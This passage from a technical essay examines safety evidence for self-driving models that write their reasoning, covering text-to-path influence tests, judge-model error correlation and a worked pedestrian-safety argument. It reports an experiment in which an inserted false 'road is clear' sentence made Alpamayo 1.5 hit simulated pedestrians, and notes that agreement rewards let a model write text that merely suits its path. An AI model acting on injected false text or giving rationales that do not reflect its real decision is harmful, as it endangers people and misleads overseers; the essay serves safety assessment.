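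| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Text replaced by dots | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

The paths of AutoVLA and ORION changed more when the text was removed or replaced with dots than when its meaning changed. Alpamayo 1.5's path changed more when the meaning changed, and all three changes of meaning affected it. Alpamayo-R1's path changed strongly only when the decision was rewritten, so a developer who had tested only that change would have overestimated how much the path depends on meaning. These measurements count movement in any direction, so they can't show that a sentence about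 stopping made the car stop. But they agree with the simulator results, which came from different roads and a different method, about which model's text matters most.

Alpamayo 1.5's text may mainly affect its speed, which the stop sentences tested. That would explain this result even though the model's path went in the stated direction in fewer than half of the steering scenes.

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to override a real hazard. They placed an obstacle on the simulated road and repeatedly inserted a sentence to tell Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The car always stopped without the sentence, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four. The model still stopped every time for a stationary car filling the lane, apparently because that obstacle was too prominent for the sentence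 to matter.

There were only four trials per condition, and the simulated images may have made the pedestrians harder to detect than real ones. Even so, the crashes are a reason not to treat the text's influence on the path as a safety benefit in itself. In a model like ORION, the meaning of the text has little effect on the path, so a sentence that falsely says the road is clear does little harm, but the text is useless as an explanation. In a model like Alpamayo 1.5, the text is a better guide to the path, but a false sentence can make the car ignore a pedestrian it would otherwise have stopped for. A developer who shows that the text influences the path has therefore also shown that errors in the text are hazards, which the safety case has to address.

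### When training rewards agreement

*Alpamayo-R1* describes a stage of training that rewards agreement between the model's reasoning text and its planned path. A program works out the intended manoeuvre from the text and the actual one from the path. The reward is 1 if they match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the program can't recognise the stated manoeuvre. The model can earn the same reward by planning a path that follows its text or by writing text that suits the path it would have planned anyway.

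NVIDIA measured the effect on a small version of the model. When the training rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, the agreement score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding the reward for agreement raised it to 0.85. The rate of close encounters with other road users did not improve, going from 5.8 to 6.2 per cent. It fell to 3.7 per cent only when NVIDIA added a separate reward for safety. So the text and path can become much more consistent without the driving becoming safer.

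Such training also changes how strongly a match between text and path supports the claim that the text influences the path. Suppose that, before the training, the two match in 90 per cent of cases if the text has influence and 60 per cent if it doesn't. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the training raises these figures to 95 and 90 per cent, the ratio falls to about 1.06, and a match provides almost no evidence of influence. A mismatch also becomes weaker evidence against influence, because it was four times as likely without influence as with it and is now only twice as likely.

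The training may also create real influence. Manalu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both report that Alpamayo 1.5 went through this reinforcement stage, unlike the released Alpamayo-R1, and the text has more effect on the path in Alpamayo 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues credit the training, but they also mention that Alpamayo 1.5 has a stronger backbone and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The evidence for influence comes from replacing the text, and the developer should repeat that experiment on the version that will drive the car. The experiment should use the paths from the action expert, because *Alpamayo-R1* describes the reinforcement training as working through the backbone's own path tokens, which the model does not use on the road.

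*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* extends the idea of rewarding agreement to the whole chain from images to action. Its reasoning traces contain a description of the scene, a justification and a decision. An automatic critic checks five links, including whether the description fits the images and whether the path fits the justification. The researchers prove that a model whose path depends on its text in this way would pass every check by a perfect critic. They add that the reverse does not hold, because a model could pass every check and still compute its path without using the text.

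One planner was trained with the critic's approval as part of its reward, and another for path accuracy alone. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, all five links held in 61.4 per cent of the first planner's outputs and 43.4 per cent of the second's. The first planner's paths were slightly less accurate, with an average error of 4.32 metres against 4.17. But Gemini, which had labelled the critic's training data, also graded these results, so some of the gain may come from learning what Gemini accepts.

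In another test in the same paper, the researchers used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images, and then to judge whether each planner's text and path responded. For the planner trained with the critic, the text responded in 18.2 per cent of scenes and the path in 31.8 per cent, but the two responded together, with the right reason, in only 7.6 per cent, or five scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 4.6 per cent, or three scenes, so the paper's claim of a 1.6-fold improvement reflects a difference of only two scenes. If the trained planner's text and path had responded independently at these rates, both would have responded in about four scenes by chance. The joint score is stricter than a simple overlap because it also requires the right reason, so this comparison doesn't prove independence, but five scenes are poor evidence that the text guided the path.

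### Putting the stated concepts on the way to the decision

Another approach is to build the planner so that it has to use what it reports. Researchers at MIT and the driverless-car company Motional did this with the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), published in *Nature* in September 2026. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they inserted a module into the middle of an existing planner. The module converts the planner's internal signals into concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". The last part of the planner must use these concepts to choose what the car does, and the car displays the same concepts to the person behind the wheel. The researchers trained the module on 130 million labelled examples and to imitate the original planner's decisions, so that the car would drive as before.

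A test on a private track shows why this could be valuable. The car kept stopping as it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the car had detected him. CW-Net's output showed that the planner was not properly configured to detect the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have hit him. A separate emergency braking system had stopped the car each time. If the planner had written "stopping for the cyclist", the explanation would have matched the scene and the car's behavior but given the wrong cause. In a larger online study with driving situations from Las Vegas, CW-Net's explanations also helped non-experts predict what a car would do.

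The design gives a developer a better starting point than free text because the concepts have a fixed place in the computation, but several things still need to be proved. MIT News describes the last part of the planner as having to use the concepts, which doesn't establish that it uses nothing else. The developer can test this by setting a concept by hand, for instance turning "close to cyclist" on and off while the images stay the same, and measuring how the path changes. A concept's score might also carry information that its name doesn't suggest. If "close to cyclist" also rises for motorcycles, the path may depend on the score as designed, but a driver who relies on the label would be misled.

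The modified planner's imitation of the original also needs checking, because its explanations apply to the original only as far as the two behave alike. A safety case that cites CW-Net should therefore either put the modified planner in the car or report how often the two planners' paths differ. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the researchers describe the system on their project page as a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. The same article reports errors in the classification of concepts. If the planner's earlier layers fail to register the woman on the crossing, CW-Net will correctly show that no pedestrian entered the decision, and the car will keep its speed. Measuring how often that happens requires a record of who was on the road.

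## Choosing evidence that does not depend on the model's account

Evidence is independent when its errors do not share a cause with the errors of the system being assessed. If a driving model fails to detect a woman on the road, a separate record of who was there helps only if whatever hid her from the model did not also hide her from the record. A second camera facing the same low sun is not independent, because the same glare can hide her from both cameras.

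### Five questions about an item of evidence

An assessor can ask five questions about any item of evidence. Who or what produced it? Which data and sensors did it come from? What training did the producer have? Who benefits if it looks favourable? Could one fault spoil both the item and the system? The last question decides whether the item is independent, and the other four help the assessor look for such a fault. The table applies all five questions to three possible records of the people at a crossing.

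| Question | The driving model's traces | A second model reading the same camera frames | People labelling a laser scan from the roadside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | The system under assessment | Another learned system | Human labellers |
| Data and sensors | The car's cameras | The car's cameras | A scanner beside the crossing |
| Training | Recorded drives with written reasons | Often undisclosed, and may overlap with the first model's | A written labelling rule |
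| Who benefits | The developer | The developer, if it chose the model | Depends on who pays the labellers, and for what |
| Fault that could spoil both | Any error of perception | Sun glare, or a gap in both sets of training data | A rule, also used in training, that leaves out people on the kerb |

The question about benefit also applies to honest teams. A team with a release date may search hard for labelling mistakes while the miss rate is above its target and stop once the rate falls below it. The final figure would then be too low even if every correction were right.

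The system can also take part in its own assessment in ways that are easy to overlook. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that software security has traditionally assumed that people analyse "an artifact that is not itself a party to the analysis". AI agents that write, test and explain code break this assumption, and "decoupled evidence" is one of Dykstra's five design principles for such systems. A driving model can influence its assessment without producing any text. Suppose the developer sends human labellers only the frames in which the model reported low confidence. The developer can truthfully state in the safety case that people labelled the frames, but those people never see the frames in which the model confidently missed someone.

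### What each kind of evidence supports and how it fails

Labels from another sensor's data support claims about detection, such as how often the model misses a pedestrian. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, would have the requirement state which pedestrians count, from what distance the model must detect them, how much of the person may be hidden and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate. The developer has to pay for the extra sensor and many hours of labelling. A laser scanner supplies its own light, so low sun affects it less than a camera, but a parked van can block both if they are on the same roof. Labels are also incomplete when people correct a program's draft and overlook what it left out. To expose both problems, a second team can label a sample from another viewpoint without seeing the draft, and the developer can count the people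 only one team found.

The labelled drives must also be new to the model. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe a six-stage process called AMLAS in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. One stage is to check the model on inputs that were not in its training data. They wrote the process mainly for conventional components such as image classifiers, so a developer who applies it to a model that also generates text has to justify doing so. Once engineers have used a set of drives to fix the model, they need a fresh set to measure it.

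Closed-loop simulation, in which the simulated world responds to the car, supports a claim about what the car would do next. If the car brakes too late, it hits the pedestrian. A recorded drive can't show this because the recording doesn't change in response to the car. The simulator is harder to validate than to run. Its pedestrians may stand out too clearly from the background, or its tyres may grip too well. The developer can look for such errors by recreating real track trials in the simulator and comparing when the model detected the pedestrian dummy and where the car stopped. If the same company supplies the model and the simulator, as NVIDIA does with Alpamayo and AlpaSim, the assessor should also ask whether the simulated scenes come from drives that the model trained on.

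Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-argument templates for Britain's defence laboratory that combine real and simulated trials with evidence about how the developer built and checked the component. Track trials support the claim that the car yields in the listed scenarios at the speeds tested. They take staff, equipment and track time, so the list is short, and engineers may tune the car to pass it. Burton adds that failures of learned systems are not spread evenly over the possible inputs, so many passes in easy conditions reveal little about the difficult ones. An assessor can expose both weaknesses by choosing some scenarios without telling the developer in advance. If the car does much worse on those, the published list was too easy or too familiar.

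Operating records support a claim about the failure rate in ordinary use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tests that measure this rate from tests that look for as many failures as possible. To measure the rate, the developer needs an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. The estimate is wrong if the car later works in a district with more schools, or if the developer has since retrained the model. Collecting the records takes a great deal of driving, and they miss any failure that nobody notices. For example, a car may pass a metre from someone it never detected and log an uneventful trip. People stationed at a few crossings can count such events to find out how many the log omits.

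A safety envelope is a simpler system that overrides the model when something comes within the car's stopping distance. If it has its own perception, such as radar, it can support the claim that the car stops even if the model misses a pedestrian. Knight and Leveson, two software-safety researchers, describe two older systems that compared the outputs of separate programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. A car in traffic has no equally safe response, so too many false alarms may lead engineers to make the envelope less sensitive, until it also misses people. Regular trials with dummies in front of the radar would reveal this.

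A working envelope can hide the faults of the model it protects, as the emergency brake did in the CW-Net trial. The developer should therefore count each time the envelope intervenes as a failure of the model, even when nobody was in danger.

Examining the model's internals supports claims about how it reached an output. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular fact from the network's internal activity. A probe for pedestrians could show that the network registered someone whom its written reasoning left out. Using a probe requires access to the network, labelled examples and specialist staff. The probe may learn to recognise the stripes of a crossing instead of the person on it, which tests on empty crossings would reveal. It can't find a pedestrian whom the camera didn't capture. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting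 Shared Error Across Models*, found that probes on two language models gave more accurate judgments than the models' written answers but not more independent ones, since the errors were about as correlated between the models (0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the written answers).

Outside assessment supports the claim that the argument holds together, and it helps counter a developer's optimism. It adds no observations unless the assessor collects some. It requires fees, time and access to confidential material, and it fails if the developer decides what the assessor sees. UL 4600 allows an "independent" assessor to work for the developer's company, so the assessor's independence needs checking. If two assessors given the same case reach different verdicts, or neither finds a planted flaw, the developer has reason to doubt the assessment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming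 Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models were unable to scheme, or covertly pursue aims of their own. Two reviewers asked whether each piece of evidence would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. They valued the exercise because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but did not find its outputs directly useful.

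### Separately written programs that failed together

A developer who accepts that a model's own account can't establish its safety may use a second model to check the first, hoping that separately made systems will fail independently. The same hope underlies N-version programming, an older technique in which several teams write programs to the same specification and a voter takes the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong on the same input.

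In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the outputs with a well-tested reference program's.

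Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas their individual failure rates imply about 126 if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes came from geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot about 180 degrees. Programmers from different universities still produced programs that failed together, apparently because the same parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

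Knight and Leveson concluded that a calculation assuming independence would overstate the method's reliability, not that the method was useless. A recent repetition supports both points. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents and tested the 48 programs that passed an entry test. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected under independence, and the shared failures often came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in a million for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed.

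A second pedestrian detector can be worth having even if its errors overlap with the first one's, but the developer can't multiply the two miss rates and put the result in the safety case.

### Language models as judges of other models

Language models often get the same questions wrong and give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option about 60 per cent of the time, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33 per cent. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors matched, even when they came from different companies. A developer who replaces a weak judge with a strong one may therefore get a judge that is more accurate but less independent.

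Adding more judges does not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

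Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, puts a number on the loss. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ,

effective number of judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Kohli tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the nine counted for about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong. High confidence does not rule out shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, although the comparison covered only 46 questions.

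Measuring the judges two at a time can understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model that reproduced the correlation between every pair predicted 2.3 per cent. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models fail together. A developer with several automatic checkers should therefore count the cases that every one of them misses.

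Choosing a judge from a different family seems an obvious remedy, but Gorbett and colleagues' analysis explains why it may achieve little. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and another accepts 5 per cent, both accept 0.5 per cent if their errors are independent and 5 per cent if their errors overlap completely. Replacing one with a model from a different family lowers the correlation between their errors, but the new model may be less accurate, which raises the share both would accept even if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of 15 models from five families. With one kind of probe, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims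 that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

Another check, which requires no labels, is to have each model judge a statement and its opposite, such as "Someone is on the crossing" and "No one is on the crossing". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whether or not anyone was there. But if the same glare hid a person from both models, both would accept the second statement and reject the first. Their answers would be consistent, so the check would miss the error.

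Shared errors can also make a judge overrate related models. Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers to mark other models, and the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company. A judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer, so this bias can arise without any preference for a familiar style. Gorbett and colleagues also cite earlier work in which judges preferred text they had generated. A judge built on Cosmos-Reason would therefore be a poor choice for marking Alpamayo's traces, since the two share a backbone.

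All these measurements come from text questions, and none gives the rate at which two vision systems miss the same pedestrian. They are still a reason to measure that rate before relying on a second model. The developer can run both models on crossings where people have labelled the pedestrians in a roadside scan, and count the pedestrians that both models missed.

### When a second line of evidence adds less than expected

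Combining different kinds of evidence should help more than adding another model, but the gain is still hard to calculate. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied a claim that a safety system fails less than once in a thousand demands. The evidence was a long series of tests without a failure and a formal verification that the system meets its specification. The tests are misleading if the oracle, the means of deciding whether each output was correct, is wrong, and the verification is misleading if the specification is wrong. These two doubts are probably linked, since anyone who misunderstood the task could have put the same mistake into the oracle and the specification.

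In one of their examples, each line alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, meaning a 12 per cent probability that the claim is false. Multiplying the two doubts would give 0.014, but the full calculation gives 0.045, about three times as much. The second line still removes almost two-thirds of the doubt. In another example, with different beliefs about the specification and oracle, adding verification to testing reduces the doubt only from 0.074 to 0.062.

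A favourable result from a second line of evidence can even lower confidence. Littlewood and Wright describe an expert who begins 80 per cent confident in the claim. Successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6 per cent, and about 10,000 tests without a failure would alone raise it to 99.96 per cent. Adding the verification to the tests lowers confidence to 96.7 per cent. The expert thinks that a system is very unlikely to be perfect, even if its specification is correct, and that any system would pass verification against an incorrect specification. A pass is therefore more likely if the specification is wrong than if it is correct, so the expert's doubt about the specification rises from about 0.04 per cent after the tests to 3.7 per cent after the verification. The expert also believes that a wrong specification usually comes with a wrong test oracle, so the tests lose much of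 their value too.

Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts hold exactly these beliefs, and their assumption about incorrect specifications is deliberately pessimistic. But the reasoning still applies to driving. Suppose the labelled drives and the track trials both use a rule that counts only people already on the crossing. If a model known to struggle in low sun then gets a perfect score on both, an assessor should suspect that the rule is wrong before trusting the score. The drives and the trials look like different evidence, but neither tests how the car responds to someone about to step off the kerb.

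Littlewood and Wright also show that confidence calculated separately for two lines of evidence can't simply be combined, because neither calculation includes how doubts about one line relate to doubts about the other. A developer who reports a combined figure has to state what the two lines have in common and how that affected the result. Otherwise, it is safer to report the lines separately.

### Waymo's separate scores for claims and evidence

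Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published a method for judging whether its own safety case is credible in *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025). Assessors score the support for each claim in two ways: procedural support is whether the company has specified a process, and implementation support is whether it can show that it applied the process. For a claim about missed pedestrians, the first might be a written method for measuring the miss rate, and the second a record that engineers used it on the current software. The assessors score the status of each piece of evidence separately from the claims.

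This separation is useful for reasoning traces because, with a single score, a good log might make up for a weak inference drawn from it.

The scores are part of a wider procedure called the Case Credibility Assessment. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes it as combining a top-down check of whether the arguments are suitable and reasonable with a bottom-up check of the evidence, including how representative and applicable it is. An assessor who adopts the method should add the five questions about independence, because a company could specify a process well, follow it exactly and still take every measurement from the same camera.

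Waymo is also assessing itself. Schnelle and colleagues intend the results mainly for internal decisions about improvement, and describe the approach as "not conclusive on its own". Self-assessment suits that purpose because the company's staff know where to look and gain little by deceiving themselves. It suits a regulator less well, because the company writes the claims, collects the evidence and awards the scores, and a belief that everyone there shares could make all three too favourable. An outside assessor could test the scores by choosing some claims at random, tracing their evidence to its source and scoring them again without seeing Waymo's results.

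### If no evidence is wholly independent

A critic could object that these standards are impossible to meet, because even the roadside scanner, the track and the emergency brake are not fully independent of the driving model. For example, the people who label the scans learned what a pedestrian is from the same culture as the people who labelled the training data. Kohli found that human annotators' mistakes were less alike than those of the nine models, but still far from independent.

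The objection is correct, but the lines of evidence in a safety case need to differ only in the ways that matter for each fault, not in every respect. Sun glare can blind a camera without affecting a scanner beside the road, even if both would miss a pedestrian behind a wall. The aim is for at least one line to detect each fault. Knight and Leveson observe that hardware designers already work this way. The designers look for failures that duplicate parts have in common and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the parts fail differently.

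A developer can do the same by listing the faults and checking which lines of evidence would reveal each one. The table does this for four faults and four lines of evidence.

| Fault | Labels from a roadside scanner | Track trials | Emergency brake with radar | Police injury records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun blinds the cameras | Shows as misses | Shows only at that time of day | Shows as interventions | Shows late |
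| A parked van hides the pedestrian from the car | Shows as misses | Shows only if the trials include a van | Hidden from the radar too | Shows late |
| The labelling rule omits people on the kerb | Does not show | Shows if an outsider chooses the scenarios | Shows if someone steps out | Shows late |
| The brakes are weak in the wet | Does not show | Shows only on a wet track | Relies on the same brakes | Shows late |

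The last column has an entry in every row because the police record an injury regardless of how the developer's software or labelling rule classified the victim. But these records reveal a fault only after the car has hurt someone. If police records are the only evidence that works in a row, the developer has a gap to close before release. The fourth row has this gap until someone runs the trials on a wet track.

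The table can't include faults that nobody has thought of. The most useful evidence for those comes from sources that don't start with the developer's own list, such as scenarios chosen by an outsider, complaints from pedestrians, and every intervention by the emergency brake or a safety driver.

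## Worked example: repairing a pedestrian-safety argument

Suppose a developer wants approval for a city car and submits a short safety argument that relies mainly on the driving model's reasoning traces. The figures in both versions of the argument are illustrative.

### The original argument

In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the argument has six goals (G), one context (C) and five solutions (Sn).

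- G1: The vehicle yields to relevant pedestrians. (Support: G2, G4, G5 and G6.)
- C1, context for G1: A relevant pedestrian is one whom the model's reasoning gives as a cause for slowing or stopping.
- G2: The model detects relevant pedestrians. (Support: G3 and Sn1, reasoning traces from 10,000 crossings.)
- G3: The traces describe the crossings accurately. (Support: Sn2, accuracy scores for the traces.)
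- G4: The model slows because of the pedestrians it detects. (Support: Sn3, the model's answers to engineers' questions after the drives.)
- G5: The planned path matches the stated action. (Support: Sn4, consistency scores for the traces and paths.)
- G6: The vehicle stops for a dummy on a test track. (Support: Sn5, records of 200 track trials.)

No chain of support leads back to its starting point, so a software check finds no loop. The assessor then finds where each solution came from. The developer found the 10,000 crossings by searching the log for the word "pedestrian". A second language model produced the scene labels behind Sn2 by reading the traces.

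| Step | Circular? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Yes | A pedestrian the model misses is irrelevant by definition |
| Sn1 to G2 | Yes | The text is evidence of detection only if the text is already known to be reliable |
| Sn2 to G3 | Yes | The scene labels came from the traces |
| Sn3 to G4 | Yes | The only evidence of the cause is the model's own account of it |
| Sn4 to G5 | No | Anyone can compare the text with the path |
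| G5 to G1 | Yes | A path that matches the text is safe only if the text is right |
| Sn5 to G6 | No | Instruments on the track recorded where the car stopped |

The consistency scores are sound evidence for G5. The step above them, from G5 to G1, is circular, so an assessor who checked only the solutions would miss the problem. Without the circular steps, only 200 track trials with a dummy support G1, and none of that evidence comes from a real street.

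### The rebuilt argument

SCSC's guidance on GSN includes a method for working upwards from the evidence. The safety-case author lists the evidence, infers the goal each item directly supports, and only then adds higher goals. The traces directly support only a goal about what the model wrote, so the developer has to collect new evidence.

The rebuilt argument also lists assumptions (A) and open defeaters (D), meaning doubts that nobody has yet answered.

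- G1: Within its operating conditions, the vehicle fails to yield in at most 0.1 per cent of its encounters with pedestrians. (Support: G2, G3 and G4.)
- C1: The operating conditions are dry city streets in daylight, at up to 50 km/h.
- C2: An encounter is one approach to a crossing that someone is on or about to step onto. The car fails to yield if it enters the crossing in front of that person or if the safety driver has to brake.
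- G2: The vehicle yields on real streets. (Support: Sn1, roadside laser scans and speed records from 3,000 encounters without a failure.)
- G3: The vehicle yields in rare and dangerous situations. (Support: Sn2, records of 400 track trials in scenarios chosen by an outside assessor.)
- G4: A separate radar brake stops the car if the model misses a pedestrian. (Support: Sn3, records of 300 track trials with the cameras covered.)
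- A1: The outcome of one encounter does not affect the outcome of another.
- A2: The 3,000 encounters have the same mix of conditions as the car will meet in service.
- A3: The software, the sensors and the way people use the car stay the same.
- D1: Only 60 of the 3,000 encounters took place in low sun.
- D2: A parked van can hide a pedestrian from both the cameras and the radar.
- D3: The street records and the track trials both rely on C2, which leaves out people who cross between parked cars.

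C2 now defines an encounter by where the person is, so a pedestrian the model misses still counts. The developer can answer D1 by collecting more encounters in low sun or by excluding low sun from C1. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar practice, in which an operator with too little evidence restricts how it uses the system, then relaxes the restrictions as confidence grows.

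None of the solutions is a reasoning trace. The developer could reasonably object that traces which match the car's path must count for something.

### What a match between text and path is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how much they count. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a path is safe, given that it matches the text, is

P(safe | match) = P(match | safe) × P(safe) ÷ P(match)

The same formula gives the probability that the path is unsafe. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(match) and leaves

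odds of safe after a match = odds before × P(match | safe) ÷ P(match | unsafe)

The last two terms form the likelihood ratio. Its numbers come from the 100 reliable pairs in *Drive the Thoughts*, where people had already checked the text against the scene. The text matched 72 of the 91 safe paths and 2 of the 9 unsafe paths.

likelihood ratio = (72 ÷ 91) ÷ (2 ÷ 9) = 0.791 ÷ 0.222 ≈ 3.6

The odds that a path is safe are 91 to 9, or about 10 to 1, before anyone compares it with the text. A match multiplies those odds by 3.6, to 36 to 1, so the probability that the path is safe rises from 91 to about 97 per cent. Counting gives the same answer, since 72 of the 74 matching paths were safe.

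People judged those matches. Only one automatic judge, a model called Jev 1.14, was nearly fast enough to keep up with the car. It raised no alarm on 53 of the 91 safe paths and 2 of the 9 unsafe ones, so the absence of an alarm favors safety with a likelihood ratio of about 2.6.

A ratio of 3.6 is informative, but it depends on only nine unsafe paths. If one more of them had matched its text, the ratio would have been 2.4, and with one fewer it would have been 7.1. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of unsafe paths that match runs from about 3 to 60 per cent, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 28 even if the figure for safe paths were exact.

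A probability of 97 per cent would also be far too low for a vehicle, because about one matching plan in 37 would be unsafe. Raising the probability from 91 to 99.9 per cent would take a ratio of about 99. The developer can't reach that by multiplying together the ratios of 3.6 from successive plans, because plans made a tenth of a second apart largely repeat the same errors.

The claim is also about yielding, but only three of the 100 reliable traces involved yielding. The rest covered other manoeuvres, such as staying in lane and following another vehicle.

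### Why the 100 pairs do not represent road driving

The researchers first chose scenes to cover 40 categories, then favoured drives that produced kinds of reasoning they had not yet seen, and sampled at random only when new kinds stopped appearing. This is a good way to find varied examples, but it makes unusual situations more common in the sample than on the road. The rate at which Alpamayo 1.5 plans a safe path in traffic could therefore be higher or lower than 91 per cent. All the scenes also came from one simulator. The researchers labelled planned paths, and the car would have replaced some of these before following them for long.

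The 100 pairs also exclude the 50 whose text people had judged unreliable, though a car in service produces such text too. Eight of the excluded paths were unsafe and 42 were safe, but the paper doesn't report how many matched their text. If all 42 safe paths matched and none of the unsafe ones did, the ratio for all 150 pairs would be 7.3. If all eight unsafe paths matched and none of the safe ones did, it would be 0.9, and a match would be weak evidence that a path was unsafe.

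The missed pedestrian belongs in the excluded group, because a trace that said the road was clear would have failed the check against the scene. When one perception error shapes both the text and the path, the two match about as often on unsafe paths as on safe ones. Suppose a share s of unsafe paths come from such errors and match their text as often as safe paths do, while the rest match as rarely as in the study. Then

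likelihood ratio = 0.79 ÷ (s × 0.79 + (1 − s) × 0.22)

If half the unsafe paths come from shared errors, the ratio is 1.6. If nine in ten do, it is 1.1. If all of them do, it is exactly 1, and a match does not change the odds. These shares are illustrative, because nobody has measured the actual share, s, for a car on the road. To measure it, a developer would need a separate record of who was there, and could use that record to count the failures directly.

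### What 3,000 clean encounters add

The street records in the rebuilt argument support a numerical bound. If the car fails to yield with probability p in each encounter, and the encounters are independent, the probability of no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

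For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 3,000 clean encounters, the bound is 0.1 per cent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) calls this calculation the Rule of Three and describes it as very accurate for large n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to doctors reading reports of operations without complications, provided there are more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can rule out a complication rate much above 3 per cent, but not one of 2 per cent.

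Under this bound, the car may never fail to yield, or it may fail nearly once in every 1,000 encounters and have had a lucky run. The bound also does not show that a 0.1 per cent failure rate is acceptable. A fleet with 20,000 encounters a day could fail to yield 20 times a day and still meet it.

The rule of three requires trials in which a failure would have shown up. The developer found the original argument's 10,000 crossings by searching the model's text, so a pedestrian the model missed could not appear among them. The crossings therefore don't support the 0.03 per cent bound that the rule would give for 10,000 trials without a failure.

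It also needs separate trials. The model makes about 60 plans during a six-second approach, so 50 approaches produce 3,000 plans. If the developer counted plans, the bound would again appear to be 0.1 per cent, but 50 approaches support a bound of only about 6 per cent.

D1 stays open because the mix of conditions also matters. The 60 clean encounters in low sun support an upper bound of only 5 per cent on the failure rate in that condition. A car that failed in one of every 30 such encounters would still have about a 13 per cent chance of getting through all 60 without a failure. To support a bound of 0.1 per cent for low sun alone, the developer would need 3,000 clean encounters.

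### From encounters to deaths per mile

The same equation explains why nobody can prove a new car's safety record on deaths by test-driving it. In a report for RAND, an American research organisation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, treat each mile as a trial. People in the United States died in motor vehicle crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013, so

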